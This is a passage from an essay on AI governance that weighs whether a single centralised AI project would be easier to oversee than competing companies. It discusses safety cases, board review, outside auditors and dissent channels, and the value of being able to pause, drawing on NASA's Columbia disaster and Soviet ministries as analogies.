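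Her board would rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The technical teams would have to present one before each stage and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it, which puts the burden of proof on the project. But she says that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. With only one developer to oversee, the board could not compare that developer's safety cases with another's, and would have to decide what a good one looks like from the only examples it had seen.

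She also wants a separate team for each approach to safety research, because nobody knows which will work. This makes the project less dependent on any one approach but doesn't produce comparators, because two teams must attempt the same task to be compared. Teams that study different questions are like the Soviet ministries, where the head of government could learn little about one from another's results. She suggests that teams could merge if one direction looked particularly promising, but that is also when a second team would be most useful for checking it.

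The features that bring in outsiders would do more. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the project recruit its board and auditors from independent organisations such as METR, partly because the project may have drafted most of the companies' own experts. She bases her channel for dissent on the nuclear regulator's, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. An employee who disagrees with the project's risk estimate has a second opinion based on the same evidence, though not one from a peer organisation. NASA also had engineers who could have given a second opinion before *Columbia* broke up, and investigators later recommended a separate technical authority to give such people power.

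### What a monopoly buys

Even if overseers would know less about a sole developer, the argument's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a monopoly would also change how the developer behaves. Companies now reserve the right to loosen their safeguards when a rival does. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a centralised project could set one list of thresholds for stopping and keep to it, without worrying that the least careful competitor would gain from the delay. MacAskill thinks that being free to stop, even for a few months, would be very valuable while AI systems are rapidly improving themselves.

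This is a strong reply, because comparison among today's developers seems to lower standards more than it raises them. A regulator would therefore lose little without that comparison. Overseers could also use the extra time for work that a company in a race would skip, such as the human sandbox trials or another 1,000 runs of a test.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the gain would be so large. Governments could restrain a race between Western companies by regulating them without merging them, which would preserve any competition between them to look safer. China might respond to a merged project by speeding up, and leaders who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it harder to stop. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives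 he considers feasible. All three stress how unsure they are.

Having time to pause is also less useful without a way to tell when a pause is needed. A company in a race may see a danger but be unable to pause without falling behind. A sole developer could pause, but its managers would have to recognise the danger from their own results. NASA's managers, who also had no competitor, took the safe return of dozens of shuttle flights that had shed foam as a reason to keep flying. If one body paid two contractors to use separate methods, and based payment on safety as well as ability, it would preserve much of the freedom to pause and some of the comparison. The contractors would still race to some extent, but the body could stop both on the same day.
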